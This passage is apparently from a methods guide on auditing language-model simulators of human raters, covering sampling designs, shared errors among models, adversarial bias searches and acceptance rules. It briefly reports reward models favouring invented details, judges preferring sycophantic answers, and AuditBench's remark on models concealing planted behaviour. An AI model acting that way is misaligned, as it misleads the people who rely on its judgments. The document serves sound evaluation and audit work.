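| Design | Disputed | Undisputed | Divergences found | Standard error, B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 45 | about 255 | 27 | 1.68 points |
| Disputed only | 300 | 0 | 90 | no valid estimate |
| Even split | 150 | 150 | 53 | 1.68 points |
| Best split | 89 | 211 | 38 | 1.54 points |

Auditing only disputed conversations finds more than three times as many divergences as a random audit, so it is the best choice for a developer who wants examples to help fix the simulator's prompt.

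Auditing only disputed conversations is a poor way to estimate anything about the whole pool. The divergence rate in the audit is 30%, while the true rate across the pool is 9%. A careful auditor would apply the 30% only to the 1,500 disputed conversations, but would still know nothing about the other 8,500. Correcting the disputed conversations alone lowers B's total from 5,600 to 5,250, so B keeps a majority that it does not have in human judgments. Auditing more disputed conversations would not help, because the other 450 divergences are in conversations that the audit never samples.

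The even split solves this problem. It finds about 45 divergences among the disputed conversations and 8 among the undisputed ones. Weighting the two groups by size, as in a stratified audit, corrects the sample's 18% divergence rate to 9%. The estimates of the divergence rate and of B's share are as precise as a random audit's, and the developer gets about twice as many examples of divergence.

### How often to audit each item

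In the example, the signal has only two values. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a general method for signals that differ from item to item, such as a confidence score. A computer decides separately for each item whether to send it to a person, with inclusion probability π*ᵢ* for item *i*. The estimate is then

average of *z* over all *N* items + (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *zᵢ*)/π*ᵢ*

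where the sum covers the audited items. This is the earlier correction for unequal inclusion probabilities. If every item has the same probability, it reduces to prediction-powered inference. For a fixed pool, its variance is

(1/*N*²) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² × (1/π*ᵢ* − 1)

with the sum now covering all *N* items. An item on which simulator and people agree adds nothing to the variance, however rarely the auditor checks such items. A divergent item adds more the smaller its inclusion probability is.

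The best probabilities follow from this formula. Let *eᵢ*² be the expected squared gap on item *i*. Raising π*ᵢ* slightly lowers the variance in proportion to *eᵢ*²/π*ᵢ*². If that quantity were larger for one item than for another, the auditor could gain by moving some probability from the second to the first. At the optimum it is therefore equal for all items, which means

π*ᵢ* ∝ *eᵢ*

The auditor should sample in proportion to the expected size of the error, *eᵢ*. When verdicts count as 0 or 1, *eᵢ*² is the probability that the item diverges, so a conversation that is four times as likely to diverge should be only twice as likely to enter the audit. This is essentially Neyman allocation applied to single items.

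In the worked example, the disputed conversations are 5.7 times as likely to diverge, so the auditor should sample them 2.4 times as often. This gives the best split in the table, 89 disputed and 211 undisputed conversations. These 300 judgments are as informative as about 360 from a random audit. If the second simulator costs a cent per verdict, running it costs $100, the price of 20 human judgments, which offsets a third of the 60-judgment gain.

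The even split samples disputed conversations 5.7 times as often as the rest, which is too often for estimating B's share. It is also risky. If the signal turned out to be useless, with disputed conversations diverging no more often than the rest, the split's 300 judgments would be only about as informative as 200 from a random audit.

The same rule applies when the auditor wants to compare groups, because an error shifts a small group's average more than a large group's. To compare the 500 dialect conversations with the 8,000 ordinary ones, the auditor should give each dialect conversation 16 times the chance of being sampled, even if both groups are equally prone to error.

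### What confidence is worth

Gligorić and colleagues tested confidence-based targeting on texts that people had already labelled: 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. As human labels came in, they repeatedly trained a small model to predict the size of GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence. They used those predictions to set each text's probability of being chosen for human labelling. The final estimate also used a tuning weight.

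They compared this with a random audit that corrected GPT-4o's labels without a tuning weight. With 500 human labels, these were the changes in effective sample size relative to using only human labels:

| Quantity estimated | Targeted, tuned | Random, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of words like "we" on perceived politeness | +319% | −8% |
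| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

These results overstate what targeting contributes, because the two methods also differ in tuning. In the two politeness tasks, the untuned correction was worse than ignoring GPT-4o, and a tuning weight alone would have removed that loss. In the last two rows, which are closest to the developer's problem of estimating a share, targeting and tuning together made each label worth only 8% and 2% more than in the untuned random audit. The gains for relationships between variables were much larger, and tuning is unlikely to explain all of them.

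Confidence is a weaker guide in Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They studied Jev, a model that rates texts against written criteria and returns a probability for each permitted answer. On six sets of texts rated on graded scales, a randomly chosen correct rating had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 57% and 70% of the time. On a seventh set, essays by learners of English, the figure was 49%, no better than chance.

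Sfyraki and Wang cast further doubt on using uncertainty to choose which items people check. They reran Zrnic and Candès's experiment, which used a survey taken after the 2020 American election, and found that random selection often gave slightly narrower intervals than uncertainty-based selection. A similar pattern appeared in two other real datasets and a synthetic one. They also proved a result in favour of a constant inclusion probability, but the proof covers only rules that ignore the individual item, so it cannot show that a good item-level signal would be useless. The experiments are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the available uncertainty scores are often too poor to help.

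### Errors that simulators share

Disagreement between simulators can only reveal errors they do not share. In the worked example, all 450 undisputed divergences are shared errors, because the second simulator agrees with the first's wrong verdict. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the second simulator's other errors are the 1,050 disputed conversations where the first is right, which brings its error rate to 15%. If the two simulators erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 135 conversations (9% × 15% × 10,000), not 450.

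Real simulators share errors to a similar or greater degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, so the majority label was unusually reliable. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

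effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such pair. The models all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, so an audit of disagreements would never have included those pairs. They gave different wrong labels on the other 22, so the audit could have caught those errors.

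Kohli's figures also show that disagreement is still informative. The majority label was wrong on 9% of the 319 pairs where the nine models were unanimous, and on 37% of the other 681. So the second premise holds here, and about 90% of the majority's errors were on disputed pairs. But more than two-thirds of all the pairs were disputed, so auditing only those would have found just 1.3 times as many errors as a random audit of the same size. Kohli had deliberately included many pairs that divide people, which probably made disagreement between the models more common than in ordinary material.

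Models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

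Kim and colleagues also compared 20 models' ratings with people's ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This task is closer to what a simulated rater does, but the correlation probably overstates the models' shared error. Both models in a pair are compared with the same human rating, so if the person rated a résumé oddly, both appear to be wrong in the same direction.

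In the persuasion study by Chen and colleagues, every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 between models and from 0.08 to 0.18 between models and people. The models shared some tendencies that people lacked. For instance, they were more easily persuaded when the original post contained many words like "I" and "my", which made no detectable difference to the people who wrote those posts. Comparing simulators with each other will not reveal a tendency they share.

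Simulators often share the errors they are most confident about, so confidence does not fill this gap. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three language models had rated the texts behind Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded sets. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 ratings (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95%. A second decision model, built by another company, did only slightly better, with 87% of its confident errors repeated.

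Some of these errors may reflect human disagreement more than model failure. On the sets with several raters per text, the raters were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But repeated errors also occurred where the raters were unanimous, and an auditor who trusted either confidence or agreement would have left most of these texts unchecked.

### Choosing a second simulator

It seems natural to choose a second simulator that shares as few errors as possible with the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) measured shared errors in a main panel of five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each used with two prompts. The ten resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

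Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of the same kind of comparison. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from faulty reference answers, since accurate models would all be marked wrong whenever the reference answer was wrong. For the ten open-weight judges, randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference answers hardly changed the correlation, but faulty answers would affect it much more for models that are wrong on only about 8% of pairs.

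Pairs made up of one leading and one open-weight model had a correlation of just 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds gave the panel the most independent information. That does not make a weak model the best choice for aiming an audit. In the worked example, these figures give the following results:

| Second simulator | Disputed | Divergences among them | Shared errors | Worth of 300 judgments, best split |
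|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 720 | 360 (50%) | 540 | about 370 |
| 85% accurate, correlation 0.31 (as above) | 1,500 | 450 (30%) | 450 | about 360 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 3,500 | 500 (14%) | 400 | about 315 |

The weak simulator shares the fewest errors with the first simulator, but it disagrees with it on a third of the pool, mostly because of its own mistakes. The strong simulator shares more than half of the first simulator's errors, but half of the conversations on which the two disagree are real divergences. The strong simulator is more useful here, both for finding examples and for estimating B's share, even though its errors are more correlated with the first simulator's.

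With any of the three, at least 400 of the 900 divergences remain among the undisputed conversations. Adding simulators would reduce that number only to the extent that they make different errors, and the auditor cannot tell from simulated verdicts alone how many shared errors remain. Estimating how many requires human judgments on undisputed conversations, so the best split allocates most of the budget to those conversations.

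### Confident errors and tiny inclusion probabilities

Sampling by stated confidence can make the estimate much less precise than a random audit would. The estimate divides each gap by the item's inclusion probability, which is very small when the simulator is nearly certain. If the simulator is wrong about such an item, a single human judgment produces a very large correction.

Suppose an overconfident simulator leads the auditor to give some conversations an inclusion probability of 0.1%, instead of the 3% they would have in a random audit. If these conversations include 20 of the 900 divergences, the standard error of B's share rises from 1.7 points to 2.2, even if the other 880 keep a probability of 3%. The developer would need about two-thirds more judgments to offset an increase of that size in a random audit.

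The auditor will probably not notice, because there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 enters the sample, and the standard error calculated from that sample will then look normal. In the remaining 2% of audits, a single human verdict shifts the estimate by 10 percentage points. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because rare, large corrections balance many small omissions.

A tuning weight can't prevent this. Gligorić and colleagues explain that it ensures using the simulator's labels is no worse than ignoring them under the same sampling rule. If that rule is bad, ignoring the labels also gives a noisy estimate, because the auditor still divides the human verdicts by tiny sampling probabilities.

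Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show the problem in real data in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They used the post-election survey to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. When they trained the predictive model on only a small dataset, sampling by its uncertainty gave a smaller effective sample size than random sampling, and results varied much more between trials.

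Li and colleagues also reused GPT-4o labels and confidence scores that Gligorić and colleagues had collected, and found that sampling by confidence often gave wide intervals. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues set the inclusion probabilities directly from the stated confidence, while Gligorić and colleagues first used human labels to learn how often GPT-4o was wrong at each level of confidence. For example, an auditor who finds that the simulator is wrong on 5% of the conversations it is "99% sure" about can use that error rate instead of the 1% implied by the stated confidence.

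### Keeping a minimum probability

The simplest protection is to mix targeted and random sampling. Zrnic and Candès set

π*ᵢ* = (1 − τ) × (targeted probability) + τ × *n*/*N*

where τ is the share of the budget that the auditor spends without regard to the signal. When they had no earlier data for choosing τ, they used 0.5. In the worked example, this guarantees every conversation an inclusion probability of at least 1.5%. One human verdict can then shift the estimate by at most 0.67 points, where an unmixed rule allowed 10.

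Mixing also limits the damage from a bad signal. With τ at 0.5, every item is at least half as likely to be selected as in a random audit, so the variance can be at most about twice as large. In the worst case, the developer's 300 judgments would give only about as much precision as 150 from a random audit.

A fixed mix gives up half of the targeting even when the signal is good. Li and colleagues instead choose the mix from data, in three steps:

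1. The auditor collects human judgments for an initial batch of items and uses them to estimate how large the simulator's errors are on each kind of item.
2. The auditor considers a range of sampling rules, from fully targeted to fully random. The authors recommend moving between them by multiplying powers of the two probabilities: (targeted)^(1−ρ) × (*n*/*N*)^ρ, rescaled to fit the budget. With ρ = 0 the rule is fully targeted, and with ρ = 1 it is random.
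3. The auditor chooses the value of ρ with the smallest estimated variance, after assuming that the error estimates from the first step are wrong by up to a set amount in whatever way would do most harm.

Without the third step, the method could end up checking the error estimates against themselves. If the auditor sets the targeted probabilities in proportion to the estimated errors and then calculates the variance from the same estimates, the fully targeted rule will always look best, however poor the estimates are. Allowing for mistakes in the estimates pushes the choice towards random sampling when the first batch is small.

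In large samples, if the estimated errors approach the true ones, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as under either extreme. In tests on surveys and labelled texts, the method was essentially never worse than random or targeted sampling and was sometimes much better than both. It depends on how much error the auditor allows for in the third step. Li and colleagues set this amount by cross-validation, trying different values on held-out parts of the data. They acknowledge that a poor choice can leave the rule too close to random sampling or too far from it.

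*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) replaces the mix with a smooth curve that turns an uncertainty score into an inclusion probability. OPAL fits the curve to minimise the estimated variance within the budget. Because items with similar scores must have similar probabilities, one badly wrong score has less influence. The curve can also level off at either end, so very low scores do not produce very low probabilities.

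OPAL minimises the variance of the estimate the researcher wants, which helps when that estimate compares groups. Ma and Candès used chest X-rays and a model's predictions to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below 40. They expected the younger group to be smaller and its predictions to be less accurate, so sampling by uncertainty alone would not divide the labels between the groups in the best way. OPAL's effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels collected, and larger than that of random sampling or sampling in proportion to uncertainty.

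The newest method, from *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, October 2026), lets the auditor choose each new item from everything not yet audited and updates the predictions after each human judgment. Every remaining item keeps a minimum probability of being chosen. In the sequential version of Zrnic and Candès's method, the auditor instead goes through the pool once and decides whether to audit each item on reaching it. Across eight datasets, the new method was more efficient than the sequential one in the vast majority of settings, but comparisons with random sampling showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurt performance.

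A simple fixed ratio is probably better than any of these adaptive methods for an audit as small as the developer's. A few dozen initial judgments would contain only a handful of divergences, too few to fit a curve or estimate errors item by item. The developer could instead sample disputed conversations at twice the rate of undisputed ones, which means about 78 disputed and 222 undisputed conversations. If disagreement is as informative as in the example, the 300 judgments are worth about 360 randomly sampled ones, nearly as many as with the best split. If disagreement is uninformative, they are still worth about 280.

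## Adversarially chosen audits

In an adversarial audit, the auditor tries to find or write items that the simulator and people judge differently. Unlike items in a targeted audit, these usually have no known inclusion probability, because nobody can calculate how likely the auditor was to think of a particular item, such as a sarcastic complaint. But the auditor can follow any hunch, including one about errors on which simulators are confident and agree with each other.

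### Hard cases and paired items

Experts often start from a theory about what a simulator will overlook. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested the idea that models respond to the wording of a moral scenario more than to its meaning. They took 30 scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They changed a few letters or words in each, so that the meaning changed, and had people and models rate both versions. These are some of the average ratings, where negative numbers mean immoral:

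| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| "Breaking" → "taking" a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

The model barely reacted to the first two changes, but it reacted slightly more than people did to the third, so it does not always ignore small edits. GPT-4o-mini is also small and old, but Schröder and colleagues found similar problems in Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used tasks chosen to test Centaur and reports a different weakness: Centaur predicts people's choices well but departs from human behaviour when it has to generate the choices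 itself.

Each of these scenarios is a paired item, meaning two versions that differ in one feature. Here the feature matters to people, but the simulator may ignore it. An auditor can also do the reverse and change a feature that people care little about but the simulator may reward. Paired tests are older than simulators of people. *Compared to What?* (2026) lists several earlier benchmarks, including WinoBias and Winogender from 2018, that compared a model's outputs on prompts differing only in demographic details.

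Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

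Across the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Models used as evaluators chose the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. But models can strongly prefer a feature and still mostly agree with people. The models chose list-formatted answers 89.5% of the time, yet the reward models (which score answers during a chatbot's training) conflicted with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually preferred the lists too.

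Models change their verdicts even after harmless rewording, so a changed verdict does not prove that the feature caused the change. *Compared to What?* therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline. If a simulator's verdict flips in 12% of pairs when the auditor adds flattery and in 10% when the auditor only paraphrases, flattery may explain only about two percentage points. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests whether adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer raises its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses pairs in which style favors the worse answer, so a judge who follows style will choose wrongly.

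### Automated search

Bharadwaj and colleagues needed 1,500 human judgments to test five features that they already suspected. Recent work tries to find unsuspected ones automatically. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for faults in a leading reward model as follows:

1. A language model writes user requests on a topic, several models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
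2. A language model reads the answers and scores, then suggests features that high-scoring answers tend to share.
3. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature. The reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compare the versions.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, generates variations on them, and returns to step 3.

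The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the candidates held up on new requests. The strangest was a preference for answers with three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led the search to typing errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces.

Claude stood in for people here, so each find is a disagreement between Claude and the reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge matters little because the faults are plainly undesirable, and they screened the candidates by hand. Their argument is convincing for the triple spaces but less so for a find about users who wanted support for a conspiracy theory. The reward model favoured suggesting that these users talk to a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Claude did not, but plenty of people might agree with the reward model.

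Using a model in place of people also hides any error that the model shares with the simulator. The same problem arises in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), where an adversary learns to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, but four people also judged 50 samples from each method.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's past errors to guide its search for biases. An answer key is used to identify the judge's wrong verdicts. The judge explains these verdicts at increasing length, and a second model looks for biases in the explanations. The biases it found raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 41.7% to 52.5% on average. But BiasScope accepts any candidate bias that raises the error rate at all, so some of the biases it finds may be noise.

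Past human judgments are a better guide if the auditor has them. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used 27,734 pairs of answers that people had compared. They trained a small neural network to sort the differences between answers into 32 features, and GPT-5.1 described each feature in words. Eighteen descriptions passed a check on further pairs. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) starts from the pairs with the largest gaps between human and model scores, and an AI agent keeps a running list of those pairs' features. An auditor can then look for more items with those features.

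Models may differ from people in one direction on some material and in another direction on new material. Wedgwood and colleagues found that models preferred answers about emotions and empathy to answers about growth and resilience more strongly than people did. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, the model judge seemed to give emotions too little weight. It gave full marks to polite answers with constructive solutions, while human raters were looking for emotional validation.

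### What a find proves

Suppose the developer's auditors suspect a problem like the one in the medical dialogues. They write 60 conversations in which the user is in emotional distress. B offers practical steps, while A first acknowledges how the user feels. The auditors use 60 of their 300 human judgments on these conversations and find 35 in which the simulator picks B and people prefer A.

Each of the 35 finds proves that a divergence exists. Together they suggest that the simulator undervalues sympathy, but they do not show how often this happens in the pool. The 58% rate depends on how skilfully the auditors wrote their conversations, none of which is in the pool. The finds also do not show that the developer's conclusion is false, because B keeps its majority unless a net 600 of the 10,000 conversations move from B to A.

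Critics can also object that hard cases are unrepresentative and that a determined auditor can make any simulator look bad. Lai and colleagues' results support this. They used BiasScope to build a harder version of an existing test for judges, and four of five strong models did no better than random guessing. If nearly every judge fails a test, a developer can't use the results to decide whether to trust one of them with ordinary conversations.

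Hard cases are still useful because they can reveal errors that simulators share, which comparing the simulators with each other does not. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), people and eight simulated raters (two models, each playing four personas) labelled clusters of possible disinformation. In one test, no more than 26% of the clusters that people had marked as off-topic were also marked off-topic by at least one simulated rater. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly found that combining judges brings them closer to the judges' shared view, not to people's.

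A random audit can also reveal shared errors, and it measures how common they are, but it will probably miss very rare ones. The objection is therefore a good reason to ignore an adversarial audit's failure rate, but not the failures it finds.

### Turning a find into a stratum

To learn how much the distress problem matters, the auditors can group the conversations that show it into a stratum. They first write a rule for the pattern that a person or program can check without knowing the human verdict. The rule might be that the user says they are upset, frightened or grieving, and B gives instructions before acknowledging it. A language model applies the rule to all 10,000 conversations and finds 400 matches.

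The auditors then send a random 60 of the 400 to people. In 24 of them, or 40%, the simulator picks B and people prefer A. In the other 36, the simulator and people agree. The auditors therefore estimate 160 such disagreements in the pool, with a 95% interval of about 115 to 205. Applying the 58% rate from the written conversations would have given 233, which is too many because the auditors had written unusually clear cases.

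Correcting for the 160 lowers B's total from 5,600 to 5,440, which is still a comfortable majority. The auditors therefore also need a random sample of the other 9,600 conversations, weighted by size as in any stratified audit. In the worked example, those conversations contain a further net 540 divergences in B's favour, and correcting for them lowers B's total to 4,900.

With the remaining 180 judgments used on that sample, the standard error of B's share is about 2.0 points, compared with 1.7 for a random audit of 300. The adversarial audit makes the overall estimate less precise because the 60 written conversations can't contribute to it and another 60 judgments went to 4% of the pool. But the developer learns that the simulator is wrong about two in five of these distressed users. A random audit would probably not have shown this, because it would have included only about 12 of them.

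If the auditors had found their 60 conversations in the pool instead of writing them, they could have counted the verdicts on them directly, as with pilot items.

A rule that covers only bereavement would leave out most of the problem, while one that covers any negative emotion might match 2,000 conversations, most of them judged correctly. Wang and colleagues' search described one fault as a preference for unsourced quotations from officials, but when they tested a broader description, they found that the reward model favoured invented details about fictitious events in general. The auditors should decide how broad the rule is before they draw the random sample, because adjusting it to fit the sampled divergences will make the problem look more concentrated than it is.

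### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines search and estimation. The auditor draws likely failures more often, but draws them at random with known probabilities, and then weights each result to undo the extra attention:

estimated divergence rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *dᵢ* × *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is 1 if the item in draw *i* diverges and 0 otherwise, *pᵢ* is the item's probability in ordinary use, and *qᵢ* is its probability in the search. In a fixed pool of 10,000 conversations, each has *pᵢ* = 1/10,000.

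Suppose 50 conversations in a pool of 10,000 contain a rare failure, and a search puts 40 of those 50 on a shortlist of 500. For each of 300 draws, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to draw from the shortlist or the whole pool, and returns the conversation afterwards. A shortlisted conversation has *q* = ½ × 1/500 + ½ × 1/10,000 = 0.00105, so its weight is about 0.095. Any other conversation has *q* = 0.00005 and a weight of 2.

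This audit finds about 13 failures on average, compared with 1.5 for a random audit. It also estimates the number of failures more precisely, with a standard error of 28 conversations instead of 41. A random audit would need about 630 judgments to match that precision. Most of the remaining error comes from the 10 failures that the search missed, because drawing one of them raises the estimate by 67 conversations, while drawing a shortlisted failure raises it by 3.

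For a fixed pool, importance sampling is close to a targeted audit with a minimum inclusion probability. It also works without a fixed pool, such as when a simulator can generate endless conversations. A language model assigns a probability to every text it might write, so the auditor can have a second model write more of the likely failures and weight each text by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. In tests on harmful requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that 1,000 samples weighted this way usually gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

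Finding a suitable second model can be difficult. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by sampling only from the original model and shifting effort towards unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. Both methods estimate how often a model produces some kind of output. To estimate divergence from people, an auditor would also need a human judgment of each sample. Neither method can weight a conversation that an expert made up, because the conversation has no known *q*.

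### When a search finds nothing

If 300 random judgments reveal no divergence, the true rate is probably below 1%. If 300 adversarial attempts reveal none, there is no such limit, because a poor searcher would also have found nothing. What the failure means depends on the searcher's ability. Let *p* now be the probability, before the search, that the simulator has a certain kind of fault, and *r* the chance that the searcher would find such a fault if it existed. After a failed search,

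probability that the fault exists = *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*)

If *p* is 50%, a failed search reduces it to 4% when the searcher finds 96% of such faults, but only to 41% when the searcher finds 30%.

An auditor can estimate *r* by planting divergences. The auditor takes conversations on which people and the simulator are known to agree, and reverses the simulator's verdict wherever a chosen rule applies, such as when the user mentions a child. The searcher then examines the altered simulator without knowing the rule. Repeating this with many rules, some affecting more conversations than others, shows which faults the searcher can find.

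Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran such a test on models that predict stroke outcomes. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed these with 8 clean models. GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times, with access only to the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of its kind. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, they amount to only 24 tests, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. If *r* is 80%, the failed search in the example above leaves a 17% chance that the fault exists.

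GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small or too local to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. A searcher's reports are therefore only possible problems until people have judged the items.

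A high success rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Liu and Yang's prompt named the three kinds of flaw they had planted, so the 96% does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind. *AuditBench* (2026) warns that models that readily admit to their planted behaviour are poor stand-ins for models that conceal it. Wang and colleagues planted preferences to test the first stage of their search. That stage worked best when the relevant feature appeared in a moderate share of the sampled answers, and worse when the feature was rare. An auditor who wants to rule out rare faults should therefore test the search on rare planted faults.

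Planted faults can also test the scores that researchers use to judge simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered simulated users in ten ways, such as telling them to approve broken work or giving them the wrong goal. Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for unaltered ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed those measures in response to such gaps, so this result is less impressive. Forcing the simulator to stop too early improved some of its scores on those measures, because the unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users do.

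## From audit result to a verdict on the conclusion

Once people have judged the audit sample, the developer must decide whether to keep the claim that people prefer B. Researchers use at least five rules for such decisions, and the same simulator can pass under one and fail under another.

A second simulator makes the rules easier to compare. Like the one in the worked example, it picks B in 5,600 of the 10,000 conversations, and its choice differs from people's in 900. But 450 of its errors favour A and 450 favour B, so people also prefer B in 5,600 conversations and the developer's conclusion is true. We'll call this simulator balanced and the original one lopsided. A good rule would usually accept the conclusion drawn from the balanced simulator and rarely accept the one drawn from the lopsided simulator.

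### A minimum rate of agreement

The simplest rule is to accept a simulator if it agrees with people on some minimum share of the audit sample, such as 90%. Both simulators agree with people on 91% of the pool, so each has a 76% chance of passing a random audit of 300 judgments. Increasing the audit to 3,000 judgments would raise the lopsided simulator's chance of passing to about 99%, making the false conclusion even more likely to be accepted.

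There is also no established score at which a model becomes good enough to replace people, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

A better measure of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tracks the net detection rate, which is the share of true cases that a rater flags minus the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Unlike raw agreement, this rate shows how much of a real change in quality would appear in the simulated scores. The lopsided simulator picks B in 98% of the conversations where people prefer B and in 16% of the others, so its net rate is 82%. The balanced simulator's figures are 92% and 10%, so its net rate is also 82%.

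### No significant difference

Under the second rule, the auditor tests whether the simulator leans towards A or B compared with people. If the simulator had no lean, its divergences would split between the two directions like coin tosses. The auditor rejects the simulator if the split is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance, usually at the 5% level, and accepts it otherwise.

Under this rule, a small audit passes almost any simulator, which gives a developer who wants a good result a reason to keep the audit small. With 30 judgments, the auditor can expect about three divergences, and even five in the same direction would not be significant, so the lopsided simulator passes 98% of the time. It still passes about 44% of the time with 100 judgments, and less than 2% of the time with 300.

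Accepting a simulator that has a lean is the error that would mislead the developer, and the chance of it can exceed 5%, because the 5% limits only the chance of rejecting a simulator that has no lean.

Very large audits have the opposite problem, because they can detect differences too small to matter. For example, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two models using people's ratings on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229 points, excluded zero but lay within the 0.25 points that the researchers considered negligible.

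### Equivalence within a tolerance margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The simulator fails unless the audit shows that its error is small:

1. Before the audit, the auditor sets a tolerance margin, δ.
2. After the audit, the auditor calculates the average gap between human and simulated verdicts, with a 90% interval.
3. The simulator passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ.

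The interval is 90% rather than 95% because this amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. A simulator whose true gap is δ or more passes at most 5% of the time.

In the worked example, the simulator gives B 56%, so the natural margin is 6 points, because B keeps its majority if the simulator overstates its share by less than that. A typical audit of 300 finds a gap of −7 points with a standard error of 1.7. The resulting interval is −9.8 to −4.2, and the simulator fails because it extends past −6. Over many repeated audits, the lopsided simulator would pass about 1% of the time and the balanced one about 93%.

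Failing does not prove that the gap exceeds the margin. Here the interval includes −6, so the true gap could be on either side of it.

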